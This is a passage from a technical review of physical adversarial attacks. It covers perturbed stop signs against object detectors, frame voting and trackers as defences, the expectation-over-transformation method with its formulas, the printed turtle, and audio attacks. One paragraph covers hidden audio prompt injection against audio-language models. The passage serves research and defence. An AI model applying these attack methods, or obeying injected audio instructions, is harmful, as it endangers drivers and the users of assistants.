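YOLO rarely misread the perturbed signs. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest. Lu and colleagues attributed the two mistakes to low resolution and ordinary detector error. Otherwise, YOLO treated the perturbed prints much like the clean ones. It detected both later than a real sign because the prints were smaller, blurrier and less reflective.

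The drive is better evidence than the A4 photographs of what a car would encounter, but it involved only a few signs. Lu and colleagues also describe the outcome without giving frame counts. Two frames a second is also slow. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 6.7 metres between frames, so it would process only about four frames over the stopping distance that Vassilev and colleagues calculate.

Lu and colleagues attribute the result to the camera never getting close enough to pick up the perturbation before the sign left the frame. A laboratory test fits this explanation. YOLO correctly detected a poster perturbed with the fast method at distances from 20 centimetres to 2 metres, except at about 20 centimetres and one particular angle, where it mistook the sign for a toilet. It did not make this mistake with the clean poster. They treat this as a first hint that angle matters too, and say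 it needs a proper experiment.

### Would a majority vote protect the car?

From these results, Lu and colleagues argue that a simple majority vote over the most recent frames could protect a car. Its camera captures a sign in many frames, from different distances and angles, and a perturbation works in only some of them, so correct predictions should outnumber wrong ones. The researchers also expect attacks to be weak at long range, so the vote should begin with a run of correct predictions as soon as the sign is close enough to detect.

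The argument can hold even if some perturbations work, but the detector must find the sign in most frames and do so before the car has to brake. The A4 figures do not meet the first condition. If those detection rates applied to successive frames of one sign, a majority vote would miss the iteratively perturbed sign at both distances, though it would detect the clean sign at half a metre. A majority vote would have worked on the drive.

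Voting is useful against ordinary mistakes. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built a traffic-sign reader that votes over five frames and then keeps a confident answer unless strong evidence contradicts it. This raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points compared with reading each frame separately. They did not test it against an attack, and Lu and colleagues observe that detector errors are "quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent". Voting removes random errors well, but if a perturbation fools the detector in frame after frame, the vote will produce the same wrong answer.

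Driving software often uses a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object across frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common setting at 30 frames a second, in which the tracker starts following an object after 6 frames with a detection and drops it after 60 without one. To make the tracker drop a sign, an attack must therefore hide it for two seconds. An attack with an independent 98% chance of success in each frame would succeed in 60 frames in a row only about 30% of the time.

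In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues found that tracking did defeat several published attacks. They filmed printed adversarial stop signs at distances from 4 to 45 metres, measured how often four detectors found them, and fed those rates into a driving simulator. The simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, because its tracker always picked up the sign in time to brake. Under one attack, for example, the sign was still detected in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, and the car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 miles per hour.

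The most successful of those attacks had an average success rate of 71.2%, but most of that average came from distances where the detector could not find a clean sign either, so the absence of violations is less surprising than it looks. Beyond 20 metres the detector found no signs, and each miss there counted as a success for the attack. Within 20 metres, the attack hid the sign in about 35% of frames, averaged over the distance bands, while the detector missed the clean sign in about 24%.

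Wang and colleagues then optimised each attack pattern for the sizes at which a sign appears between the point where the car can first detect it and the point where it must brake. The violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. These patterns came from a deliberate search over many sizes, so they do not contradict what Lu and colleagues found for ordinary perturbations, but they show that a vote across frames gives little protection if an attacker can choose the frames in which the attack succeeds.

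On a real road, missed detections also tend to come in a block. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) put a printed patch of this kind on a stop sign and drove towards it. The patch had no effect from 20 to 12 metres, then hid the sign in 78% of frames from 12 to 8 metres, in all frames from 8 to 4 metres, and in 46% over the last few metres. Lu and colleagues would expect the patch to fail at first, since the camera could not capture its pattern well enough. A vote across frames would have identified the sign at that stage, but the system would have had to keep that result through the block of misses that followed.

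A faster car can be easier or harder to attack, depending on how it combines detections across frames. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, the car stopped only after detecting the sign in three frames within a short time, at least two of them consecutive. Without a defence, it missed more stops as its speed increased, probably because it had fewer chances to collect the three detections. *SoK* (2022), a study of attacks on autonomous driving, found that low speed could help the attacker when the car used a tracker. One attack could succeed at 10 miles per hour because the sign stayed hidden for enough consecutive frames for the tracker to drop it.

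An attacker can also target the tracker itself. Jia and colleagues made the detector place a car's box slightly to one side of its true position, which caused the tracker to estimate the car's motion incorrectly. In recorded driving videos with digitally added patches, three consecutive frames of this misled the tracker nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time.

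Some newer driving systems use a model that describes the scene in words and recommends an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in simulation, using patches optimised for slightly varied views and placed on a bus shelter and a billboard. The unsafe recommendations lasted six to eight consecutive frames on average, with half a second between frames. A rule requiring three to five frames to agree would have accepted them.

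### The question they left open

The value of a vote therefore depends on whether someone can make a pattern that stays adversarial from most viewpoints. Lu and colleagues did not try to make one. They made each perturbation from a single image of a sign at a single size, so their results concern survival by chance, which was poor when the distance changed.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues thought that a pattern that worked from most viewpoints would reveal a good deal about how deep networks represent images. In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) still found no evidence that such a pattern existed for detectors. By December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) had produced some, though only with large, visible changes to the sign. Athalye had already produced such patterns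 for classifiers in a reply to the July paper.

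## The rescaled cat and the printed turtle: searching for robustness directly

When Athalye answered Lu and colleagues on 17 July 2017, he first showed how fragile an ordinary perturbation can be. He had altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the most probable label again. In a picture 299 pixels wide, this enlargement about the centre moves even the outermost pixels only 0.3 of a pixel.

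labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the post in which the research group behind the printed turtle presented it, has a similar example. The same network labelled a perturbed cat as guacamole, but a slight rotation brought back the right answer. These are single pictures chosen to make a point, so they give no failure rate. Both perturbations were also aimed at a chosen label, and the method that did this in the 2016 photographs was the least durable of the three.

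Athalye then made a picture of the cat that stayed adversarial at every scale he wanted, even when he changed only the cat's pixels. He added rotations, shifts, noise and changes of brightness to the search and made a picture that withstood those too. He tested it on new, randomly chosen transformations, so the search had not simply fitted a fixed list.

### Averaging over transformations

An ordinary attack searches for an image that fools one classifier. Athalye treated each random rescaling, followed by classification, as a separate classifier and searched for one image that fooled them all. Athalye and colleagues generalized this into a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

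The attacker first chooses a distribution *T* of transformations, for example all rotations up to 20 degrees, each equally likely. If *x* is the original image, *x′* the altered one and *y<sub>adv</sub>* the chosen label, the problem is

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon.$$

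The first part is the average log-probability of the chosen label after a random transformation. The second limits the average distance *d* between the altered and original images, measured after both undergo the same transformation.

The logarithm penalizes an image that works well half the time and fails the other half. Suppose an image gives the chosen label a probability of 0.99 under one transformation and 0.0001 under another. The average of the two natural logarithms is about −4.6. An image that gives the label a probability of 0.6 under both transformations has a much higher average, about −0.5.

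Nobody can try every rotation between two angles, so the average has to be estimated. The distribution *T* doesn't depend on the image, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a random sample of transformations can estimate it:

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_{x'} \log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} \log P(y_{adv} \mid t_i(x')).$$

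At each step, the attacker draws *n* new transformations and applies each to the current image. For each transformation, the attacker computes a gradient that shows how to change the untransformed image, then moves that image in the average direction. Athalye and colleagues could compute these gradients easily because their transformations of flat images had the form *t(x) = Ax + b*, in which every new pixel is a weighted sum of old pixels plus a constant. If *g* is the gradient at the transformed image, the gradient at the untransformed image is *A*<sup>T</sup>*g*. For a shift, multiplying by *A*<sup>T</sup> moves the gradient back by the same number of pixels.

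In practice, they replaced the strict limit on distance with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2\big].$$

LAB encodes colour so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. The constant λ sets how much visible change the attacker will accept for a higher probability of the chosen label. As with the L-BFGS attack on stop signs, the perturbation has no fixed cap.

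### A four-pixel example

A linear score over four pixels illustrates the effect of the averaging. The weights are (3, −1, 3, −1), and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 1 to raise the score. The ordinary attack follows the signs of the weights and adds (1, −1, 1, −1), which raises the score by 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8.

Now suppose that half the time the image shifts by one pixel before it reaches the classifier, with the last pixel moving to the front. When it shifts, the perturbation becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1) and lowers the score by 8, because each change keeps its size but is now multiplied by a weight of the opposite sign.

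To use EOT, the attacker averages the gradients for the two cases. Without the shift, the gradient is (3, −1, 3, −1). The shift moves this list back one place, giving (−1, 3, −1, 3). The average is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the attacker raises every pixel by 1. This adds 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4 to the score, with or without the shift.

The new perturbation is more robust but has a weaker effect. If the classifier changes its answer once the score has risen by 4, the new perturbation works on both the shifted and unshifted images. If the score must rise by 5, the budget must grow by a quarter, to 1.25 per pixel. The ordinary perturbation would need only 0.625 per pixel to reach 5, but it would work only on the unshifted image.

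Sometimes no perturbation budget is large enough. With weights of (1, −1, 1, −1), the gradient for the shifted image is (−1, 1, −1, 1), the opposite of the gradient for the unshifted image, so the average is zero. Any perturbation that raises the score of one image lowers the score of the other by the same amount.

### Why the zooms should be random

An attacker who expects zooms between 1 and 5 times could save effort by averaging over only five settings, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This should work better than an ordinary attack, which considers only the unzoomed picture. But the first cat failed at a zoom of 1.002, so an image that works at these five settings could still fail between them, at 1.5 or 2.7 for example.

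EOT draws new zooms at every step. A perturbation gains little by exploiting the details of one zoom, because that zoom is unlikely to come up again. Over hundreds of steps, the search covers the range of zooms much more densely than a short fixed list could, with the same amount of computing per step.

A fixed list may still be good enough if it is long and varied, and some of the speech recognition attacks described below use several hundred fixed rooms.

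### A thousand flat images

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with a randomly chosen target label for each. The classifier was again Inception v3. They drew every transformation at random from these ranges:

- a change of scale between 0.9 and 1.4 times;
- a rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way;
- a change in brightness of up to 5% of the full range, or about 13 levels out of 255;
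- random noise with a standard deviation of up to 10% of the full range, or about 25 levels;
- a shift to any position that kept the image within the frame.

They tested each image under 1,000 new draws. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time and the true label 0.9% of the time. The rate for the attacker's label had a standard deviation of only 4.4 percentage points across images, so the method worked on nearly all of them. Accidental errors can hardly explain this, because they almost never produce the attacker's label.

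This refutes the idea that no perturbation can survive a changing view, but it only partly answers the stop-sign experiments. Changing the scale from 0.9 to 1.4 is equivalent to moving a camera from about 1.6 metres away to 1 metre. Lu and colleagues had compared photographs from 1.5 metres and half a metre, a threefold change, and a car approaching a sign covers a much wider range. They also focused mainly on detectors, whereas Inception v3 is a classifier.

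### From pictures to objects

Rotating a solid object reveals some surfaces and hides others, which rotating a flat picture cannot imitate. Athalye and colleagues therefore let the attacker change the object's texture, the coloured pattern on its surface, and used rendering as the transformation. Each random *t* wraps the texture round the object and produces a picture of the object with a particular pose, distance and background.

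The same mathematics still applies, because once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of points on the texture plus a constant. The rendering can therefore be written as *Mx + b*, where *x* is the texture. To build *M*, Athalye and colleagues modified a standard renderer to output which points on the texture contribute to each pixel. *M* has to be rebuilt for every new pose, so sampling takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, they reused up to 32 of the 40 poses they averaged over at each step from the step before.

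They took ten 3D models (a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi) and gave each one 20 random target labels, making 200 adversarial objects. Over 100 random poses of each object, the classifier chose the target label 83.4% of the time on average and recognised the true object only 1.1% of the time. It recognised the unaltered models 68.8% of the time.

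The results varied much more than those for flat images, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points and a long tail of low scores. Athalye and colleagues tried four values of λ for each object and label, aiming for an adversariality above 90%. The average was 83.4%, so they must have missed that target for many pairs.

The objects could rotate to any angle, but the simulated camera's distance varied by only 20%, from 2.5 to 3 units. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about viewing angle but weak evidence about distance, which was the main obstacle for the stop signs.

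### The turtle and the baseball

An attacker who makes real objects also has to allow for the printer, the lighting and the camera. Athalye and colleagues could not model these exactly, so they used crude random changes with wide ranges. The simulated light could halve or double the brightness and then add or subtract up to 15% of the full range. Each colour channel could also vary separately by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, because colours differed noticeably between their 3D prints. They also added camera noise.

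The researchers printed two objects in colour, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. They photographed each one 100 times while walking round it and moving it up and down.

| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised the unperturbed prints every time, so printing and photography alone did not cause these errors. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the intended one. The turtle's next most common labels were revolver, holster and assault rifle, and the baseball was often labelled coffee or a bakery. An attacker who needed only a weapon-related label for the turtle would therefore have succeeded more than 82% of the time.

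The network did not classify the turtle as a rifle in 18 of the 100 photographs, although labsix's post, the best-known description of the result, says that it does so "at every viewpoint". Two objects are too few to tell whether the gap between 82% and 59% comes from the shape, the target label or luck. Athalye and colleagues also chose the viewpoints by hand, so the percentages don't estimate how often either object would fool the network elsewhere.

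The experiment also lacks a comparison that would help here. Athalye and colleagues photographed unperturbed objects, but no turtle with an ordinary perturbation. Their figures show that a deliberate search can succeed on a solid object, but not how much worse an ordinary attack would have done on the same one. (Later experiments with sound make that comparison.)

### What robustness costs

Athalye and colleagues report that withstanding a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Rotations of up to 30 degrees require a smaller one than rotation, shifting and rescaling together, and solid objects usually need larger changes than flat pictures. The average distance from the original, measured per pixel in LAB colour, was 0.000056 for the flat images and 0.0059 for the simulated objects, roughly a hundred times more. The two sets differ in more than the range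 of views, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of that range. Some of the perturbations were invisible, but others were easy to see.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes two ways EOT can fail. The attacker's budget may be too small, as in the four-pixel example when the score has to rise by 5. Or the range of transformations may be too wide for any perturbation to work. The paper gives the extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which erases the perturbation.

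Sampling also takes computing time. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which designs patches for the edges of traffic signs, uses four random transformations per step, because using more would increase computing time proportionally, although it would also improve robustness. Too wide a range of transformations can also stop the search from finding anything. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) therefore keeps to ranges justifiable for a road, such as perspective changes of up to 35 degrees.

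Athalye and colleagues make clear that EOT also gives no guarantee outside the chosen range of transformations. For an attack in the physical world, that range is always a guess about what the camera will see, and it can include the wrong types of transformation as well as the wrong limits for each type. Yuan and Zhang tested this in *AdvScene* (2026), using printed patches and 3D reconstructions of real places.

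Yuan and Zhang compared two ways of predicting whether a patch would work from a given viewpoint. Predictions made by warping a flat picture of the patch, as many versions of EOT do, agreed with real photographs 93.5% of the time, while those made by rendering it in the reconstructed scene agreed 99.3% of the time. The flat method made large errors close up and at a slant, where it could predict a high success rate for a patch that almost never worked. Patches that succeeded from the viewpoint they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of views, but including realistic geometry in the search widened that range.

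An attacker can also sample some transformations more often than others. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2025) describes a program that learns which transformations to optimize against for each image, instead of sampling them all equally often. Its perturbations protect photographs from misuse, but they have to survive transformations just as an attacker's do.

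### The same idea in sound

In speech recognition, playing a recording through a loudspeaker is the counterpart of photographing a printed image. An attacker adds a quiet perturbation to a piece of music so that a speech recogniser detects a command in it. This can work every time when the recogniser receives the recording as a file, but playing it aloud adds room echoes and equipment noise, and the recogniser no longer detects the command.

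Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, applied EOT to this problem. They attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns sound into text. To imitate a room, they used its impulse response, a recording of how the room echoes after a very short sound. Combining this with any other sound, through an operation called convolution, gives a good approximation of how that sound would arrive at a microphone in the room. If *x* is the music, *v* the perturbation and *l* the phrase the attacker wants, the problem is

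$$\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim H,\; w \sim N(0,\sigma^2)}\big[\mathrm{Loss}(\mathrm{MFCC}(\tilde{x}),\, l) + \epsilon \lVert v \rVert\big], \qquad \tilde{x} = \mathrm{Conv}_h\big(x + \mathrm{BPF}(v)\big) + w.$$

BPF is a filter that keeps the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, where loudspeakers and microphones distort it less. Conv<sub>h</sub> adds a room's echoes using an impulse response *h* from a collection *H* of 615, and *w* is random noise. MFCC is the summary of the sound's frequencies that DeepSpeech takes as input. Here ε is the weight of a penalty on loudness, not a budget.

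They hid three phrases, "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google", in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. For each of the six combinations, they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed exactly as intended in all ten plays through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and all ten over FM radio.

These perfect scores slightly overstate how reliable the perturbations are. Yakura and Sakuma played about 500 intermediate versions of each recording and reported the quietest perturbation that never failed. A version with a true success rate of 80% would pass all 20 plays about once in 87 attempts, so a few such versions could have passed by luck.

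In the six recordings, the perturbation had between 5% and 95% as much power as the music. They could use quieter perturbations when they accepted any version that worked at least half the time. Perturbations that worked ten times out of ten needed between 1.1 and 4.1 times as much power as those, depending on the clip and the phrase.

They also removed parts of the simulation to see which ones mattered. With no filter, echoes or noise, the method was equivalent to an earlier attack on DeepSpeech, and it failed over the air. The filter and noise together were enough for "hello world", but the perturbation had to be more than twice as powerful as the music. Adding the room echoes cut the power needed by a factor of 22 for the Bach and 36 for the pop song. Simulating the echoes helped, even though more transformations generally require a larger perturbation, because the real room adds echoes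 whether or not the attacker has planned for them. An attacker who leaves them out of the simulation needs a louder perturbation to overcome them.

Between 32% and 56% of the 25 listeners heard something abnormal, depending on the recording. But none of them made out the hidden phrase unaided, and at most 8% picked it correctly from a list of eight.

### Speech and audio models since 2025

More recent systems combine speech recognition with a language model, so they can answer or act on a spoken request. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked one of these, Qwen2-Audio, in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, and made the comparison that the turtle experiment lacks. They optimised four seconds of noise to make the model produce a chosen phrase, such as "Hey Qwen", then played the noise from a laptop and recorded it on a phone.

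Noise made without any simulated transformations worked every time as a file but never when played aloud. Including random time shifts in the search made no difference, and neither did adding random background noise. When the search combined time shifts with random gaps in the frequency range, which imitate the losses in a loudspeaker and microphone, success rose to 70%, and with background noise as well it reached 100%. These percentages come from ten outputs the model generated with different random seeds. They are good evidence that the choice of transformations matters, but little evidence of how well the noise would work in other rooms or at other distances.

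The same noise also failed outside the range it was made for. The attack stopped working completely when Sadasivan and colleagues changed the sample rate of the phone recording by 20%, and whenever they ran the recording through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound. They expect an attacker who knew about these steps could include them in the search.

An attack is harder when it must produce an exact transcription. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) averaged over more than 700 simulated rooms at every step, and the best recording produced exactly the intended text in four plays out of ten. Without the simulated rooms, the same settings never succeeded, and about 87% of the words were wrong. Leaving out the random time shifts reduced success to one play in ten.

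Protopopov also found, to his surprise, that penalising the audible parts of the perturbation made the attack more reliable. Without the penalty, the recording never produced the exact text. However, the search with the penalty ran for 11.5 hours instead of one and raised the penalty only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, so the extra searching may explain some of the gain. Listeners could still hear the result as noise, and he gave up on making it quieter because the number of steps required was growing exponentially.

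Distance matters for microphones as it does for cameras. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) designed a perturbation to protect people's conversations from automatic transcription, and included room echoes in their method for playing it aloud. They tested it on commercial assistants whose internals they could not access. At 10 centimetres, the perturbation spoilt the transcription of all ten recordings on Google Assistant and Apple's Siri, and four on Amazon's Alexa. At 50 centimetres, it spoilt five on Google Assistant, eight on Siri and three on Alexa.

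The test was generous because Jin and colleagues played each recording three times, kept the best result, and counted any sufficiently wrong transcription as a success. Some rival methods did better at 20 centimetres than at 10, which they attributed to background noise making the assistants transcribe more words wrongly. As with photographs, an attack can appear to succeed when the transformation alone caused the error.

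The unknown conditions need not be physical. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in audio files that a user might give to an assistant along with a question. The attacker can't know the question, so the search averaged over many possible ones. On questions not used in the search, these files triggered the intended behaviour more than 77% of the time, compared with 18% to 65% for files made for a single question. The tests were entirely digital and used no loudspeaker.

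Averaging is not always enough. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) sought perturbations that would survive compression by Opus, a format common in internet calls and voice messages. They ran every sound through Opus itself during the search, then calculated the gradient as if Opus had changed nothing, much as Xu and colleagues did with their printer. When they altered the sound wave directly, the attack on Qwen2-Audio succeeded at most 26% of the time. When they instead altered EnCodec's internal representation of the sound and converted that back into audio, success rose to 80–88% at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

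Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to the perturbations' frequencies. Compression discards detail that people are unlikely to hear, much of it at high frequencies. The perturbations made through EnCodec had 88% of their energy below 4,000 hertz, compared with 70% for the others, so more of it survived. Averaging over simulated compression was still necessary. In a test on music, perturbations made through EnCodec without simulated compression never worked at the three lowest Opus settings, while those made with it succeeded up to 60% of the time. The attack on Qwen2-Audio also carried over to MP3, which the search had not used, but it worked only 2% of the time with AAC, another common format.

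An attack developed without simulated playback can apparently survive a loudspeaker too. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a neural network's description of the sounds in a sentence and used a second network to turn the description back into speech. They played 100 of these sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them on phones. The recogniser's word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for clean speech played and recorded the same way.

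That counts as survival by chance. The task was easier than Yakura and Sakuma's because any wrong words counted as a success, and the test was quiet, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and only three people's voices. But the clean recordings rule out the room as the main cause of the errors. The altered sentences probably survived because they still consist of speech-like sound, which loudspeakers and microphones reproduce well, whereas fine noise added to a recording is easily lost.

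## Road signs with stickers, and the detectors that still saw them

Athalye answered the stop-sign experiments with a picture of a cat, while Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used real stop signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), they designed black and white stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Lu and colleagues objected that ordinary detectors still recognized the stickered signs. Within about a year, three groups, including Lu's, had made signs that detectors missed, though only with changes that anyone could see.

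### Stickers optimised over many photographs

An attacker cannot alter the scenery behind a road sign, and a camera on a car may not pick up a faint perturbation at all. Eykholt and colleagues therefore used a strong perturbation and confined it to parts of the sign. They photographed stop signs from various distances and angles and in different light, added simulated crops and changes of brightness, and searched for one perturbation δ that worked across the whole collection:

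$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big).$$

The last term averages the loss of the classifier *f<sub>θ</sub>* for the attacker's label *y\** over photographs *x<sub>i</sub>*. *T<sub>i</sub>* fits the stickers to each photograph so that they turn with the sign. The method uses the same averaging as EOT but adds real photographs, because simulated changes may miss some physical effects.

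The mask *M<sub>x</sub>* is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, and the first term penalises large changes inside it. The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours, so a colour the printer can match exactly adds nothing.

To decide where to put the stickers, they first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The remaining changes marked the areas where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then placed sticker-shaped masks there and ran the search again.

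"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" attacked two classifiers, one trained on 17 kinds of American road sign and the other on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones. In the laboratory, the researchers photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The American classifier gave the label the researchers had chosen to all 15 photographs of a sign with abstract stickers, and to all 15 of a full-size poster with a subtler pattern. Stickers resembling graffiti worked in 10 of the 15, and all five failures came from 3 metres or closer. Against the German classifier, abstract stickers worked in 12 of the 15.

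For the road test, they filmed from a car that started about 76 metres from the sign and drove at up to 20 miles per hour. They cropped every tenth frame to the sign and classified it. The American classifier read the stickered sign as the chosen speed limit in 84.8% of these frames, and the German one gave the label chosen for it in 87.5%. The American classifier recognised the clean sign every time, so the drive did not cause its errors.

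Some of these successes had small margins. From 1.5 metres away and 45 degrees to the side, the American classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. But the stickers worked over a much wider range of distances than those used to test the turtle or the flat pictures.

### The same videos in front of detectors

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published images and videos. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region. Both detectors found every stickered or poster-covered stop sign in the still images, and did about as well on these signs as on real ones in the videos. Lu and colleagues gave no frame counts because they thought the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

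They attributed the difference to cropping. The classifiers received a picture of the sign alone, resized to 32 by 32 pixels. A sign that is 40 pixels wide in one frame and 300 in another fills the same small grid after a tight crop and a resize, and only the amount of detail differs. Resizing also removes most of the slant. A sign seen from 60 degrees to the side looks half as wide as it is tall, and stretching the crop into a square restores its proportions. If they were right, the tests had never exposed the stickers to most of the changes in scale and angle that they seemed to survive.

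A detector has to locate the sign, and it does so imprecisely. Under a common test, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size passes even when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. The sticker pattern must therefore work at many positions within the box. YOLO also uses an object's surroundings, which a tight crop removes, and each of its predictions draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels. Lu and colleagues suspected that a 32-by-32 image is easier to attack because fewer pixels need to change.

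Lu and colleagues concluded that attacking a sign classifier is no threat by itself, because no car receives signs already cropped. Eykholt and colleagues had followed an established design for sign recognition, in which a program crops the sign before classifying it, but some part of such a system must still find the sign. Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune. They thought a pattern was more likely to fool a detector occasionally, from the right viewpoint, than from every viewpoint. A pattern that worked from every viewpoint would, in their view, also raise the question of how a network's errors could be so orderly.

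Eykholt and colleagues later confirmed that they had controlled the cropping by hand. They repeated the test of the abstract stickers with pseudo-random crops that kept most or all of the sign in view. The American classifier then gave the attack's chosen label 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind, including the chosen one, 90% of the time. For the German classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%. Imprecise cropping made the chosen label less frequent, but the classifiers still seldom gave the right one. The crops also removed most differences of scale, so the test addresses only part of the objection.

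A simpler explanation for the October result is that the search used only two small sign classifiers, so the stickers would have had to transfer to detectors with a very different design. The videos show that these particular stickers did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. To find out whether detectors resist stickers in general, someone had to optimise a pattern against a detector.

### Optimising over video frames

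In December 2017, Lu and colleagues searched for a pattern that would lower Faster R-CNN's average score for "stop sign" across video frames. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. In every frame they marked the eight corners of the sign by hand, so that a program could map a flat pattern onto the sign at the right angle and brightness. They ran the search on frames from 12 of the videos, used five more videos to decide when to stop searching, and kept the last five for testing.

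At each step, the program mapped the gradients from all the frames back to the flat pattern, averaged them, and changed every pixel by the smallest possible amount in the indicated direction. Larger steps stalled the search. Producing a pattern usually took hundreds or thousands of steps.

A tiny change was enough to fool Faster R-CNN on a single image. When the change was confined to the sign, the detector labelled the sign a vase. Fooling it on many frames took large, obvious changes to the sign. Penalizing departures from the original altered the pattern but did not make it faint.

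In an experiment with faces, smaller changes mostly failed on new images. Lu and colleagues filmed a still face five times and took 20 frames from each video. They used three videos to search for a perturbation and tested it on the 40 frames from the other two. With a small perturbation, a face detector based on Faster R-CNN found the face in none of the 60 search frames but in 29 of the 40 new ones. With a medium perturbation, it found the face in 27 of the new frames. With a large one, it found the face in only one of the 100 frames. The small perturbation had overfitted to the search frames, just as an attack on a few fixed zooms may fail at the zooms between them.

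They also tried confining the pattern to a small region, as a sticker would. On image files, this occasionally hid distant stop signs from detectors but not nearer ones, and never hid a face.

### Three printed signs

Lu and colleagues printed three adversarial patterns, stuck them on a real sign and drove past. All three had worked well as image files. Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 of 110 frames with the first pattern, 10 of 110 with the second and 1 of 40 with the third. In print, only the third, which was by far the most extreme, clearly worked overall.

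| Printed pattern | Frames with the perturbed sign detected | Frames with a clean sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

The clean sign was only 51 centimetres wide, against 76 for the perturbed ones, so the comparison somewhat understates what the patterns did.

The background made a large difference. Against trees, Faster R-CNN found the third sign in 13 of 77 frames and the clean sign in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found the third sign in 65 of 132 frames and the clean sign in 80 of 128. In the closest shots against the sky, it found the third sign in 48 of 51 frames and the clean sign in 45 of 51, so the pattern had no visible benefit for an attacker. Lu and colleagues suggest that poor contrast with the trees may have helped hide the third sign.

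The first pattern also had a partial success that doesn't show in the totals. When the sign was far away against trees, the detector found it in 12 of 34 frames with the pattern, compared with 33 of 34 for the clean sign. Against the sky, the detector missed even the clean sign in most frames, so that half of the comparison is nearly useless.

Lu and colleagues found it hard to make a detector miss a nearby stop sign. In July, by contrast, their perturbations on A4 paper had worked from close up and become less effective with distance. The difference is probably due to the much coarser patterns used on the stop signs.

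The researchers attributed the gap between digital and printed examples to practical factors such as printing errors, lighting and the camera's sensor. Their search had simulated the angle and brightness of each frame but not the effects of the printer. They thought more accurate modelling might narrow the gap.

### Blurring separates faint patterns from obvious ones

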